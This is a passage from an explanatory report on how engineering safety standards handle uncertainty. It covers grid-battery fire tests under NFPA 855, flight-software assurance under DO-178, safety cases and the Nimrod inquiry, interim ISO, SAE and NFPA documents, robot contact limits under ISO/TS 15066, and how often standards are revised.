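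A barrier also has to work after the battery has failed. Distance is the most dependable barrier because a leak or power cut cannot disable it. Sprinklers, fans and sensors are more vulnerable. EPRI cites factory audits that found fire-suppression defects in 26 per cent of the units inspected and temperature-control defects in 18 per cent. Such faults can be fixed before delivery, so these are not failure rates in service. But EPRI also found that some fires grew during commissioning because monitoring and communications were not yet running. Switching off suppression during the large-scale test is therefore sensible, because it stops a manufacturer from relying on equipment that may be broken or not yet connected.

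An assumed-failure rule may also weaken the incentive to prevent fires. A product that burns completely but leaves its neighbours unharmed can pass the large-scale test. The cell and module tests remain, but most manufacturers no longer have to test whether a whole rack can stop thermal runaway. However, the 2026 edition of NFPA 855 sets requirements for active systems that stop runaway from spreading, such as targeted cooling. UL allows the old unit test for evaluating them.

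### The dispute over cost

The industry objected to the original spacing rule because it spread batteries over more land. NFPA Journal (2019) called the rule controversial because one attraction of lithium-ion batteries is that they store a lot of energy in a small space. The fire-safety argument for the rule was that a fire spreading sideways can overwhelm a sprinkler system.

Manufacturers can also point to how rarely cells fail. The American Clean Power Association cites estimates from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 40 million cells, and the Chinese manufacturer CATL reports one in a billion. EPRI found that the failure rate of grid-scale batteries fell by 97 per cent between 2018 and 2023. These figures are good evidence that grid batteries rarely burn, but they are a weak argument against containment. The cell figures leave out leaks and bad wiring, and a 97 per cent fall in the rate leaves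 the number of fires unchanged if installed capacity grows 33-fold.

After McMicken, LG Chem argued that a proper emergency plan would have kept the door shut and that the company had advised against opening it. An article in Utility Dive gave the fire service's side, which was that the firefighters had followed the latest training and information available to them and a potentially avoidable explosion still happened. Better plans would help, but only if the right advice reaches a crew in time, whereas equipment that keeps gas from building up protects a crew even if no advice reaches them.

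Local officials had begun to ask for large-scale tests before any standard defined them. NFPA's *TIA Log No. 1852* (2025), a proposal to amend the 2026 edition early, explained that officials wanted evidence about faults and outside fires that UL 9540A did not then cover. The American Clean Power Association, the industry's main trade body, has not opposed the new test. It acknowledges the test's high cost and urges manufacturers to collect the optional data, since they are already paying to run the test.

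Losing one container in a field is acceptable partly because a power company can afford it. The same test would offer little assurance to someone sleeping beside the battery. The 2023 edition of NFPA 855 prohibits permanently installed batteries in bedrooms, regardless of test results.

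## Requirements on process and argument: software safety

A tester can set fire to a battery enclosure to test its worst failure, but a program has no single worst failure to trigger. Standards for flight software therefore consist largely of process requirements, which are rules about how a company develops, checks and documents a product.

### Why flight software has no target failure rate

US rules for airliners require system failures with worse consequences to be rarer. Rushby (2015) describes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* how engineers first saw aircraft software as an addition to mechanical and analogue equipment and tested its reliability statistically, as they did for that equipment. During certification projects in the late 1970s, they recognised that programs had become complex enough for design errors to be a concern.

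Statistical testing could not settle that concern because it would take billions of failure-free hours. So in the safety analysis of an aircraft system, the hardware has a failure rate, while the software has a grade for how rigorously its developers worked. This grade, called the development assurance level (or the software level in RTCA's standard DO-178), depends on how bad a failure would be.

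The first DO-178 (1982) described best practice in general terms and sorted systems into critical, essential and non-essential. Companies complied by meeting its intent. DO-178A (1985) was more specific and had three levels, but companies and regulators argued over which documents a company had to submit. Some people also read it as forbidding any order of work except the "waterfall", in which developers finish each stage before starting the next. According to a history that Rushby quotes, people generally failed to understand why the requirements existed.

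RTCA rewrote the standard completely as DO-178B in December 1992, partly to depend less on the few experts who knew what regulators would accept. Holloway notes in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that compliance with DO-178B was the main route to approval for about two decades.

| Level | Worst effect of a software error | Objectives in DO-178B | What the tests must exercise |
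|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: could prevent continued safe flight and landing | 66 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount of code |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the software requirements comply with the requirements for the whole system. Someone other than the author must check some of the objectives, and more of them at higher levels. The current edition, DO-178C (2011), has 71 objectives at Level A. The main text otherwise changed little, because the committee was instructed to stay compatible with DO-178B. New supplements cover techniques such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software.

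### Tracing and testing the code

Developers refine the system requirements they receive from the aircraft's designers into high-level software requirements, then (at Level C and above) into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and finally into code. Traceability, a record of the links between these stages, lets a reviewer find the code that implements a requirement or the requirement that justifies a line of code. Code that traces to no requirement may do something nobody asked for. If developers add a requirement of their own, they must report it to the people who assess the system's safety, because it could create a hazard.

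Ground spoilers show how the testing rules work. These panels on top of the wing rise after landing to reduce lift, so that the wheels can brake. Suppose the requirement is to raise them only if the pilot has armed them (A) and either both main landing gears carry weight (B) or the wheels are spinning fast (C). The correct logic is "A and (B or C)", but the programmer has written "A and (B and C)".

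| Test | Armed (A) | Weight on both gears (B) | Wheels spinning (C) | Required result | Result from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up | Up |
| 2 | No | No | No | Down | Down |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Up | **Down** |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Down | Down |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Down | Down |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Up | **Down** |

Test 1 executes every statement, which is enough for Level C. Tests 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for Level B, but neither test reveals the mistake.

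Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 3 and 4 differ only in A, tests 3 and 5 only in B, and tests 5 and 6 only in C. Tests 3 and 6 expose the mistake. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so one with 20 conditions may need only 21 of about a million possible combinations.

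Testers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. If some code did not run, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary.

Correct code would pass all six tests even if the requirement were wrong. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with similar logic landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a shifting wind. One main gear touched down about nine seconds before the other, and its wheels slid across the water without spinning up. The spoilers stayed down during that time. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died, although the software had worked as its designers specified.

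### What DO-178 leaves to others

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C implies but never states. It finds that the argument infers safety from correctness. This inference holds only if the requirements include everything needed for safety, which DO-178C relies on a separate safety assessment to ensure. If the requirements overlook a hazard, developers who follow the standard will build software that is correct but does not address that hazard.

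The same separate assessment sets the software level. If it rates a catastrophic failure as minor, developers will do far less checking than they should. Holloway and Graydon doubted that the two processes could stay separate as designers give more functions to software.

They also had trouble finding reasons for the objectives. RTCA had written DO-178C jointly with EUROCAE, its European counterpart, and the joint committee had tried to write a full rationale. Members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but agreed little on why, and even less on why a given objective applied at one level and not another.

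So the committee reached consensus on a list of tasks but not on what each task achieves. This is a practical way to finish a standard, but it makes the standard harder to adapt. A company may propose another method if it explains how that method meets the safety objectives. Rushby pointed out that this is hard when the standard gives no explicit rationale for its own methods. The next committee has a similar problem, since it cannot tell which objectives are useless for a new kind of software.

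### IEC 61508 keeps the numbers

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, sets target failure rates. It grades each safety function, such as stopping a machine when someone reaches into it, by safety integrity level (SIL). The table gives the failure-rate limit for each level for functions in frequent or continuous use, and the failure-free test time needed to support that limit at 95 per cent confidence.

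| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Engineers can compare the hardware's random failure rate with the target. For software, IEC 61508 lists development techniques and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each safety integrity level (SIL). A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must justify the omission. Each level has both a target failure rate and a set of recommended techniques, but no body of data shows that software written with the SIL 3 techniques fails less than once in 10 million hours.

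A number has an advantage over DO-178's letters because people can compare it with experience. IEC 61508 allows developers to reuse old software as "proven in use", but *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 post to a system safety mailing list, criticised the requirements for this route as weak, amounting to a demand for adequate documentation. At SIL 3, serious evidence would be about 30 million recorded hours in similar conditions, with a reliable way of detecting failures.

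### Whether process rules work

The usual evidence for DO-178 is aviation's safety record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, although some came from software that correctly implemented faulty requirements. That record is impressive given how much software airliners contain. The exception became much more important in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as Boeing had specified. The record looks much worse if these count as software accidents, and if they don't, it shows only that the software was programmed correctly, not that it was safe.

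It is also unclear how much of the good record is due to the standard. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway (2015) described a May 2014 NASA workshop on how to find out. They argued that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that the experiment is unplanned if nobody collects the right data.

Graydon and Holloway listed several reasons why the record does not settle the matter. Developers' care might explain both their compliance with the standard and the safety of their software. Nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and doing so would be difficult because serious failures are rare and assessors seem to differ in strictness. A standard may also work better for older systems than for more complex or autonomous ones.

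Before testing whether a standard works, researchers have to decide what "working" means. It could mean that compliance limits the uncertainty about a safety claim or makes particular mistakes rarer. It could also mean that the standard teaches developers, keeps incompetent ones out of the market, or gives certifiers a reason to refuse a bad product. Some workshop participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without a standard.

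The last two meanings matter to a committee that wants to borrow from aviation. If DO-178 works mainly because certifiers can refuse approval and experienced firms do the work, adopting its objectives alone in a new industry will not produce the same results.

One proposal at the workshop was to find out whether software developed at higher levels has fewer dangerous faults. That comparison would be imperfect, because firms may give the most critical software to their best engineers. Researchers could test single techniques in controlled experiments, but a technique's value may depend on the others used with it. Opinions on MC/DC differed, and there was little public data. Companies hold much of the evidence and fear that sharing it could lead to lawsuits or help competitors, so Graydon and Holloway suggested a trusted broker that would collect and anonymise it.

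### The federal software standards that failed

Outside aviation, the US government tried to standardise software development in general, with poor results. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025), a law journal article, recounts the efforts of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. A 1965 law instructed the agency to develop uniform federal computing standards. In the first decade it issued 27, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and punched cards.

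NIST had early success with the programming language COBOL, which it adopted as a federal standard in 1972. It also checked whether compilers, the tools that translate code into machine instructions, handled COBOL correctly. But it did not issue standards for the next two languages, FORTRAN and BASIC, until 1980. NIST told agencies to use only approved languages, while commercial developers moved to more capable ones, such as C. NIST had dropped the restriction by the mid-1980s.

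The standards for the development process did worse. Guidelines issued in 1976 specified what developers should document at each stage of a project. At a workshop six years later, NIST admitted that many software users did not know about them, and the more common view among attendees was that following them did not produce useful results. In 1983 NIST recommended a detailed plan for checking and testing at the start of each project. Planning everything before writing code typically led to delays, higher costs and features that did not meet users' needs. Commercial firms ignored the government's standards and competed successfully on cost and quality. NIST later stopped specifying minimum checking tasks for non-critical software.

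Choi gives three reasons for the failure. Writing a standard was slow, taking about three years when NIST did it alone and five when it worked with an industry body. The later standards covered activities so broad that nobody could measure compliance. Finally, experts did not agree on best practice, so NIST let developers use their own judgement, and compliance became extra paperwork to justify decisions they had already made.

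Encryption was the exception because an encryption algorithm performs one mathematical function, so experts can compare candidates and NIST can check that a product implements the chosen one correctly. The Data Encryption Standard of 1977 lasted about two decades, despite justified suspicions that the National Security Agency had weakened it. NIST chose its successor in an open competition and published it in 2001.

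Choi's history is strong evidence that a committee cannot create agreement on good practice by writing a standard. It is weaker evidence about safety, because most of the software was not safety-critical and many developers never followed the standards. DO-178 covers a much narrower field than those standards did. An agency that disliked NIST's rules could buy commercial software, but an airliner manufacturer cannot avoid the FAA by finding a less demanding customer.

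### The safety case

If no fixed list of tasks suits a new product, a regulator can make the developer choose the tasks and defend the choice. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rushby traces the idea through British industry. The nuclear industry began to write narrative justifications of its designs after a fire at the Windscale site in 1957. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the official inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore oil and gas.

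Safety cases got their modern structure because of software. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that used computers for more functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative of their safety cases, so they began to require an explicit argument for why the evidence showed that the safety goals were met.

A structured safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them, usually through smaller claims. For the spoilers, the main claim might be that they rise within two seconds of any landing. It could rest on these smaller claims:

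1. Within one second of touchdown, either both gears carry weight or the wheels are spinning. The evidence is records of test landings.
2. The software sends the command within half a second of either signal. The evidence is tests and timing analysis.
3. The panels rise within half a second of the command. The evidence is tests of the hydraulics.

The argument is that the delays add up to no more than two seconds. DO-178 would cover only the second claim. The Warsaw landing would refute the first, and a reviewer who knew about wet runways could have objected to that claim because it is written down. A list of completed objectives would not have to include it.

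Standards for cars, railways and radioactive waste recommend safety cases, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). UL 4600, first published in 2020, makes a safety case its central requirement for autonomous vehicles. The manufacturer must argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe throughout its life, and the argument must cover maintenance and the vehicle's effects on other road users. The standard sets no pass mark for driving and no number of test miles. The safety case must address UL 4600's long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the manufacturer must explain why any required item doesn't apply. An independent assessor then reviews the case. The manufacturer must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims remain true once the vehicle is on the road.

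These lists let a committee pass on what it knows without prescribing a design, and the committee can add to them after an accident. But UL 4600 lets each manufacturer decide how much safety is enough, so two manufacturers could both comply while accepting quite different risks.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

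The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". A passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* attributes this to a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave called the result essentially a paperwork exercise and insisted that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety", as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

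The safety researcher Nancy Leveson raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which examined safety cases in the narrow sense of arguments for why a system is safe. People who write such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson also suggested that regulators who read the argument come to share its writers' way of thinking when they should be challenging it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cited research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

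Defenders of safety cases can also cite the Nimrod accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. This blames the people rather than the method, but a method that works only for skilled and careful people gives little protection when others use it. The two sides also disagree about what the accident shows about bureaucracy. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to achieve it.

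The accident statistics are no more decisive. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, from the consultancy Noetic Group, questioned this "bold statement". Offshore oil is dangerous with or without safety cases, so comparing it with aviation reveals little about either method. Rushby cites a fall of more than 75 per cent in reportable British offshore accidents within a decade of the change to safety cases. This is better evidence because it compares the same industry before and after, but the Piper Alpha disaster probably led to other changes that could also have reduced accidents.

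The most useful reply to the objection about confirmation bias is that other kinds of assessment suffer from it too. Ladkin (2014), in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* on the same mailing list, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs under conventional rules should be immune. The Boeing 787's battery suggests they are not, since Boeing and the FAA shared a mistaken belief about what could start a fire.

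Rushby accepts that the bias is a danger and proposes ways to reduce it. Several reviewers with different points of view should search for defeaters, specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail, much as engineers search for hazards in a design. Rushby would also require the reasoning to be strictly logical, like the addition of the spoiler delays, so that all the doubt lies in the evidence and reviewers know where to look. That doubt is harder to quantify. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice.

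Rushby's largest concern was that few people would review a safety case written for a single product, whereas a whole industry examines a standard. Committees could address this by writing safety case templates for companies to adapt to their products. Future editions of DO-178C could be templates of this kind. Writing them would also require the committee to state its reasons, which the DO-178C committee could not agree on.

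Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) support safety cases, but they consider confirmation bias a credible criticism and note that almost no research has tested whether safety cases work.

### When nobody has listed the failure

Process rules can catch some failures that nobody predicted. Tracing and coverage checks may reveal a function that a programmer left in the code but no requirement mentions, and independent reviews can find a misread requirement. But all these methods compare the software with something already written, so the software can pass every check if the requirements omit a hazard.

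A safety case has a similar gap at a higher level. In an example from Holloway and Graydon, an argument that the developers have eliminated all identified hazards may rely on the assumption that they have identified every credible one. Writing that assumption down invites people to challenge it, and someone outside the project may know of a hazard the developers missed. But a review that finds no missing hazards is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

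Monitoring in service can help if it measures effects and not just known causes. An airline that recorded the time from first touchdown to spoilers rising could detect a delay without having foreseen that a wet runway and a shifting wind might cause it. Suppose those conditions delay the spoilers on one landing in 100,000. A programme of 1,000 test landings would have about a 1 per cent chance of encountering the problem, while a fleet making 1,000 landings a day would encounter it about every three months. On most of those landings the aircraft would still have enough runway to stop, and the record would show the delay before anyone was hurt.

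## Interim documents and emergency amendments

Service records can reveal problems that no committee foresaw, but only once the product is in use. A committee that expects to learn this way can publish an interim document, which needs less agreement than a full standard or has a shorter life. If it finds a gap in a published standard, it may be able to amend the text before the next edition. Regulators have similar tools.

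### What ISO and IEC publish

ISO and IEC let a committee publish a Technical Specification (TS) when the subject is still developing or when a draft standard has failed its vote. To meet an urgent market need, a committee can publish a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), either by writing one as a forerunner to a standard or by adopting a document that an outside organisation has already published. A TS or PAS may contain requirements, but a Technical Report (TR) contains only information, such as a survey of current practice or the reasons for the rules in a related standard.

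| | Technical Specification | Publicly Available Specification | Technical Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of the P-members voting | More than half of the P-members voting | More than half of the P-members voting |
| First review | Within five years | Before it expires | Within five years |
| Longest life | No limit | Six years, then the committee converts it or ISO and IEC withdraw it | No limit |

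Only the votes of participating members (P-members) count towards approving a Technical Specification (TS) or a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). A full standard is blocked if more than a quarter of all votes are against it, but this rule does not apply to a TS or PAS. If 20 P-members vote and nobody else does, a full standard needs 15 votes in favour, a TS needs 14 and a PAS needs 11, so a PAS can go ahead with nine countries opposed.

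The interim route is also quicker. A full standard that goes through every stage spends at least 38 weeks in ballots and comment periods, but a PAS must pass only one eight-week ballot. In a list of new projects from early 2026, ISO (2026) commonly gave committees 36 months for a full standard and 24 for a TS.

According to ISO's help pages, a Technical Specification (TS) is for immediate use and for collecting feedback. One committee or two may publish competing specifications with different technical solutions, provided that neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. This suits subjects where nobody knows which solution is best, although manufacturers may choose the easier one.

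None of these documents binds anyone by itself, but a contract or regulation can cite a PAS as easily as a full standard.

### SAE, ASME and the FAA

SAE classifies its documents mainly by how settled their content is. A standard records broadly accepted practice. A recommended practice gives guidance and may include data that engineers do not yet widely accept, while an information report collects reference material. Among its lithium battery documents, the packaging test for cargo is a standard, the method for finding a battery's worst credible thermal runaway is a recommended practice, and the explanation of the packaging test is an information report.

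These labels do not limit how others use a document. SAE first published its levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5, as an information report in January 2014. In September 2016 it raised them to a recommended practice, and the US Department of Transportation adopted them in its policy on automated vehicles that same month.

The committee that maintains ASME's boiler code also approves Code Cases, which are rulings on materials and methods that the code does not cover. Manufacturers may choose to use them if the local authority consents. Cases once expired after three years unless the committee renewed them, but they now remain available until it annuls them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately reviews the cases for nuclear plants and accepts some only with extra conditions.

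The FAA writes special conditions itself, without a consensus process. It normally invites public comment first, and the conditions bind the applicant for the aircraft model they cover. An earlier document, the issue paper, records the FAA's and the applicant's positions on a certification question and may lead to a special condition or an agreed means of compliance. Issue papers are generally not public, so a standards committee working on the same problem may never see the reasoning in them.

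### ISO 21448: three and a half years as a PAS

In January 2019, ISO published ISO/PAS 21448, which covers car hazards that arise without a malfunction. It was intended mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at SAE levels 1 and 2, where a human still supervises the car. Developers could apply it to higher levels, but the document warned that they might need further measures. This limit was sensible because a driver who can take over provides some protection against scenarios the developers have missed.

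The full standard followed in June 2022. It covers all levels of automation, has a new clause on monitoring vehicles after release, and is about 180 pages long, more than three times the length of the 2019 version. It also changes the terms for driving scenarios from "safe" and "unsafe" to "not hazardous" and "hazardous".

Putze and colleagues found that the 2022 text left the meaning of "hazardous behaviour" unclear, and the change of wording did not settle it. The committee widened the scope and added procedures after three years of use, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from users' feedback, because the committee was already working towards a full standard when the PAS appeared.

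### ISO/TS 15066: how hard a robot may touch a person

Industrial robots traditionally worked behind fences. A robot that shares its space with people may touch them, so engineers need to know how much force is acceptable. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, set a general limit of 150 newtons of static force or 80 watts of power. The 2011 edition dropped both figures and left the limits to a risk assessment while a committee worked on better figures.

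ISO/TS 15066 followed in February 2016. Researchers at the University of Mainz had pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The specification set the pressure limit for each point at the 75th percentile of these readings, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. The limits for total force came from a survey of published research. In a brief impact, most parts of the body may receive twice the force allowed in a sustained squeeze. The specification gives no such allowance for impacts to the head.

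Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. If all the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, the highest safe relative speed is

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part, given by 1/μ = 1/m(body) + 1/m(robot). For the robot, the specification uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the load.

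A robot with 30 kg of moving parts carrying 5 kg has an effective mass of 20 kg. The impact limit is 280 newtons for both the chest and the hand.

| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Combined mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 40 kg | 25,000 N/m | 13.3 kg | About 0.5 m/s |
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75,000 N/m | 0.58 kg | About 1.3 m/s |

The hand allows a higher speed because it is light and moves out of the way. A trapped hand cannot move away, so the lower limit for squeezing applies. A sharp edge may also exceed the pressure limit even when the total force is acceptable.

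This method gave designers figures to calculate with, but its inputs were uncertain. A hundred healthy adults are a small sample of the people who work near robots, and the onset of pain is only a proxy for injury, which researchers cannot ethically measure in volunteers. The specification's introduction stated that the figures would probably change in later editions.

In February 2025 ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218. Part 2, which covers complete robot installations, absorbed the material from ISO/TS 15066, including its contact limits, which are largely unchanged, and added guidance on measuring force and pressure. The new edition also uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot", because the same arm may be safe with a soft gripper and dangerous with a knife.

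### ISO/PAS 8800: from one interim document to two more

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. Fourteen months later, on 10 February 2026, it registered proposals for two successors. Part 1 would cover definitions and concepts, and Part 2 general requirements. According to ISO's list, both would be PAS documents, with no target dates given. Neither proposal had gone to a vote when ISO compiled the list.

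Splitting the document could let the committee revise its requirements without reopening its vocabulary, and it leaves room for further parts. The choice of another PAS suggests that the committee did not think the subject was ready for a full standard. ISO 21448, by contrast, moved from a PAS to a full standard in a single step.

### How NFPA amends a standard between editions

NFPA usually revises NFPA 855, its standard for installing grid batteries, every three years. If a change cannot wait, anyone can propose a Tentative Interim Amendment (TIA). According to NFPA (2013), the public may comment, and the technical committee then votes separately on whether the change is technically right and whether it is an emergency. The committee recommends the amendment only if at least three-quarters vote yes on both questions. If 40 members vote, and 35 think the change is right but only 28 (70 per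 cent) think it is an emergency, the committee does not recommend it. The Standards Council, which oversees all NFPA's committees, considers the ballot and the comments and decides whether to issue the amendment.

The amendment is tentative because it has not been through the full procedure, and interim because it lasts only until the next edition. It automatically becomes a proposal for that edition, and the committee must consider it again under the ordinary rules. Once issued, it changes the text of the standard, but cities that adopted the earlier text as law generally have to adopt the amendment too before it is binding there.

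An amendment proposed in January 2013 illustrates the purpose of the procedure. Tests had found that zinc coatings inside some steel conduits could make fire-resistant copper cables fail early, and UL withdrew its certification of all such cables in September 2012. NFPA's standard for passenger railways still required certified cables, which nobody could now supply. The amendment would have replaced the certification requirement with a furnace test in which each cable had to work for at least an hour in the type of conduit planned for it.

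Other proposals in the same newsletter were more like corrections. One would have replaced "audiovisual" with "audible and visible" in the rules on hospital nurse-call systems, because manufacturers took "audiovisual" to mean two-way speech. Another added a missing unit to a table of pipe failure rates at liquefied gas plants. At a rate of one in a million per metre each year, 100 metres of pipe has a one in 10,000 chance of rupturing in a year. A reader who applied the rate to the whole pipe would underestimate that risk by a factor of 100.

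The procedure has become routine. NFPA's log numbers for proposed amendments rose from 1090 in that newsletter to 1901 in April 2026, when HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update* reported on several at once. That is about 60 a year. All three editions of NFPA 855 have drawn at least one:

- NFPA's *TIA Log No.: 1486* (2020) proposed separate sprinkler rules for battery groups above and below 50 kWh. Comments closed in March 2020, seven months after the first edition came out.
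- An amendment to the spacing rules for home batteries took effect on 14 September 2023, 20 days after its issue, as NFPA (2023) records.
- The third, proposed amendment 1852, concerned the large-scale fire test in the 2026 edition.

### Amendment 1852

The 2026 edition gave only guidance on how to run its new large-scale fire test, because no consensus method existed when the committee prepared its second draft. CSA Group then published a method in its 2025 standard C800. Jody Leber of CSA Group submitted amendment 1852, which would have required manufacturers to use C800's procedure as well as UL 9540A. Comments were due by 17 October 2025.

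The proposal justified its urgency by citing an advance in protecting life or property for which no alternative method was in use or available to the public. It argued that without a defined test, manufacturers would produce inconsistent results and the confusion would last until the edition after 2026. The need was real, since local officials were already asking for such tests.

The claim of an emergency was weaker. The committee had known about the gap when it drafted the edition, and since then a document that could fill it had become available. UL was also revising UL 9540A to include a large-scale test, which TechConnect expected in early 2026, so waiting would probably have delayed the requirement by months, not the three years until the next edition. The amendment would also have made CSA Group's procedure mandatory shortly before UL, its competitor, published another. CSA Group had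 an interest in that result, but this does not make the safety argument wrong.

UL's sixth edition came out in March 2026 and filled the gap without any change to NFPA 855, which already required testing under UL 9540A. Dana Parmenter, a CSA Group vice-president, said in Energy-Storage.news' *UL9540A* (2026) that UL 9540A and C800 now had complementary roles and that manufacturers might use both to show that they met NFPA 855. That description would be unlikely if NFPA 855 required C800. The American Clean Power Association's May 2026 history of the test also does not mention the amendment. It therefore seems very likely that amendment 1852 did not take effect.

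### Is it worth publishing early?

The strongest argument for interim documents is that people will use the technology anyway, and a shared provisional method is better than a different private one in every company. CSA Group, for example, published the first version of its *Large-scale fire test (LSFT) procedure* in late 2024, over a year before UL published its own. Results from one procedure are easier to compare, even if the procedure later turns out to need improvement.

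The same document shows the drawbacks of publishing quickly. According to its preface, it is "not a consensus product" and no CSA technical committee had formally reviewed or approved it. The American Clean Power Association found it less detailed than the guidance in NFPA 855. CSA Group put the test through a consensus process the following year, and officials who had relied on the first version had to decide whether its results were still good enough. These drawbacks are tolerable in a voluntary test, but they would be much less acceptable if the document set a limit on how much risk neighbours must bear, because the neighbours had no part in writing it.

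Another advantage is that an interim document can state uncertainty openly. ISO/TS 15066 warned that its contact limits would probably change and placed them in an informative annex, which contained no requirements. In practice the warning had little effect. Companies that install robots treated the limits as pass marks, and suppliers sold instruments for checking them. Designers need numbers, so the only detailed set available will become the norm however it is labelled. A committee can reduce this problem by publishing the spread of the data beside each limit, so that users can see how many volunteers felt pain below it.

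Committees promise feedback more often than any other benefit of provisional documents, but someone has to collect results from users and compare them with the original assumptions. ISO/TS 15066 remained in force for nine years, although ISO's rules at the time recommended a maximum of six for a Technical Specification. The 2026 Directives set no maximum. A committee may confirm a TS after its first five years and give it up to 12 more, so a text from 2027 could stand until 2044 after a single review. The Directives require the committee to judge that the document is still valid, but not to gather new evidence from its use.

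Regulators can also fall into the habit of reusing earlier requirements. The FAA reused the Airbus A380's battery conditions for the 787, and it has continued to issue special conditions for lithium batteries model by model. Working model by model lets the FAA tighten the wording for the next aircraft without a general rulemaking, as it could after the 787 fires. But a condition copied from one project to the next can look better tested each time, even if nobody has checked whether it fits the new project.

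The six-year limit on a PAS is only a partial remedy, because a committee can replace one PAS with another. ISO/PAS 8800 will reach its limit at the end of 2030, but if its two proposed successors come out in 2027, they could last until 2033. Whether that is a reasonable extension or a way to avoid the deadline depends on what the committee learns from the cars in the meantime.

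## How often standards are revised and what triggers it

Whether a committee learns anything from a provisional text depends partly on when it next revises the document. Under a fixed schedule, such as NFPA's three-year cycle, the committee revises whether or not anything has gone wrong. Incident-led revision starts when an accident or near miss exposes a gap. Under continuous maintenance, people can propose changes at any time, and the committee publishes each change once it has agreed on it.

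ASME combines two of these approaches for its boiler code, publishing a new edition every two years and issuing Code Cases in between. ISO and IEC have a form of continuous maintenance for documents that need frequent changes. They can appoint a maintenance agency to update the text or keep the standard as a database. ISO has such an agency for its country codes, which change when a country is renamed or divided. Continuous maintenance works well for lists of facts but is harder to use for a safety limit, such as how hard a robot may press on a person, because each change alters how much risk people bear and what manufacturers must pay.

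### How long editions have lasted

| Standard | Editions | Gap | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178B to DO-178C, flight software | 1992 to 2011 | 19 years | New development techniques, such as formal methods |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | 2011 to 2025 | 14 years | Robots working beside people, and new data on contact limits |
| IEC 61508, safety-related electronics | 1998–2000 to 2010 | 10 to 12 years | Planned maintenance |
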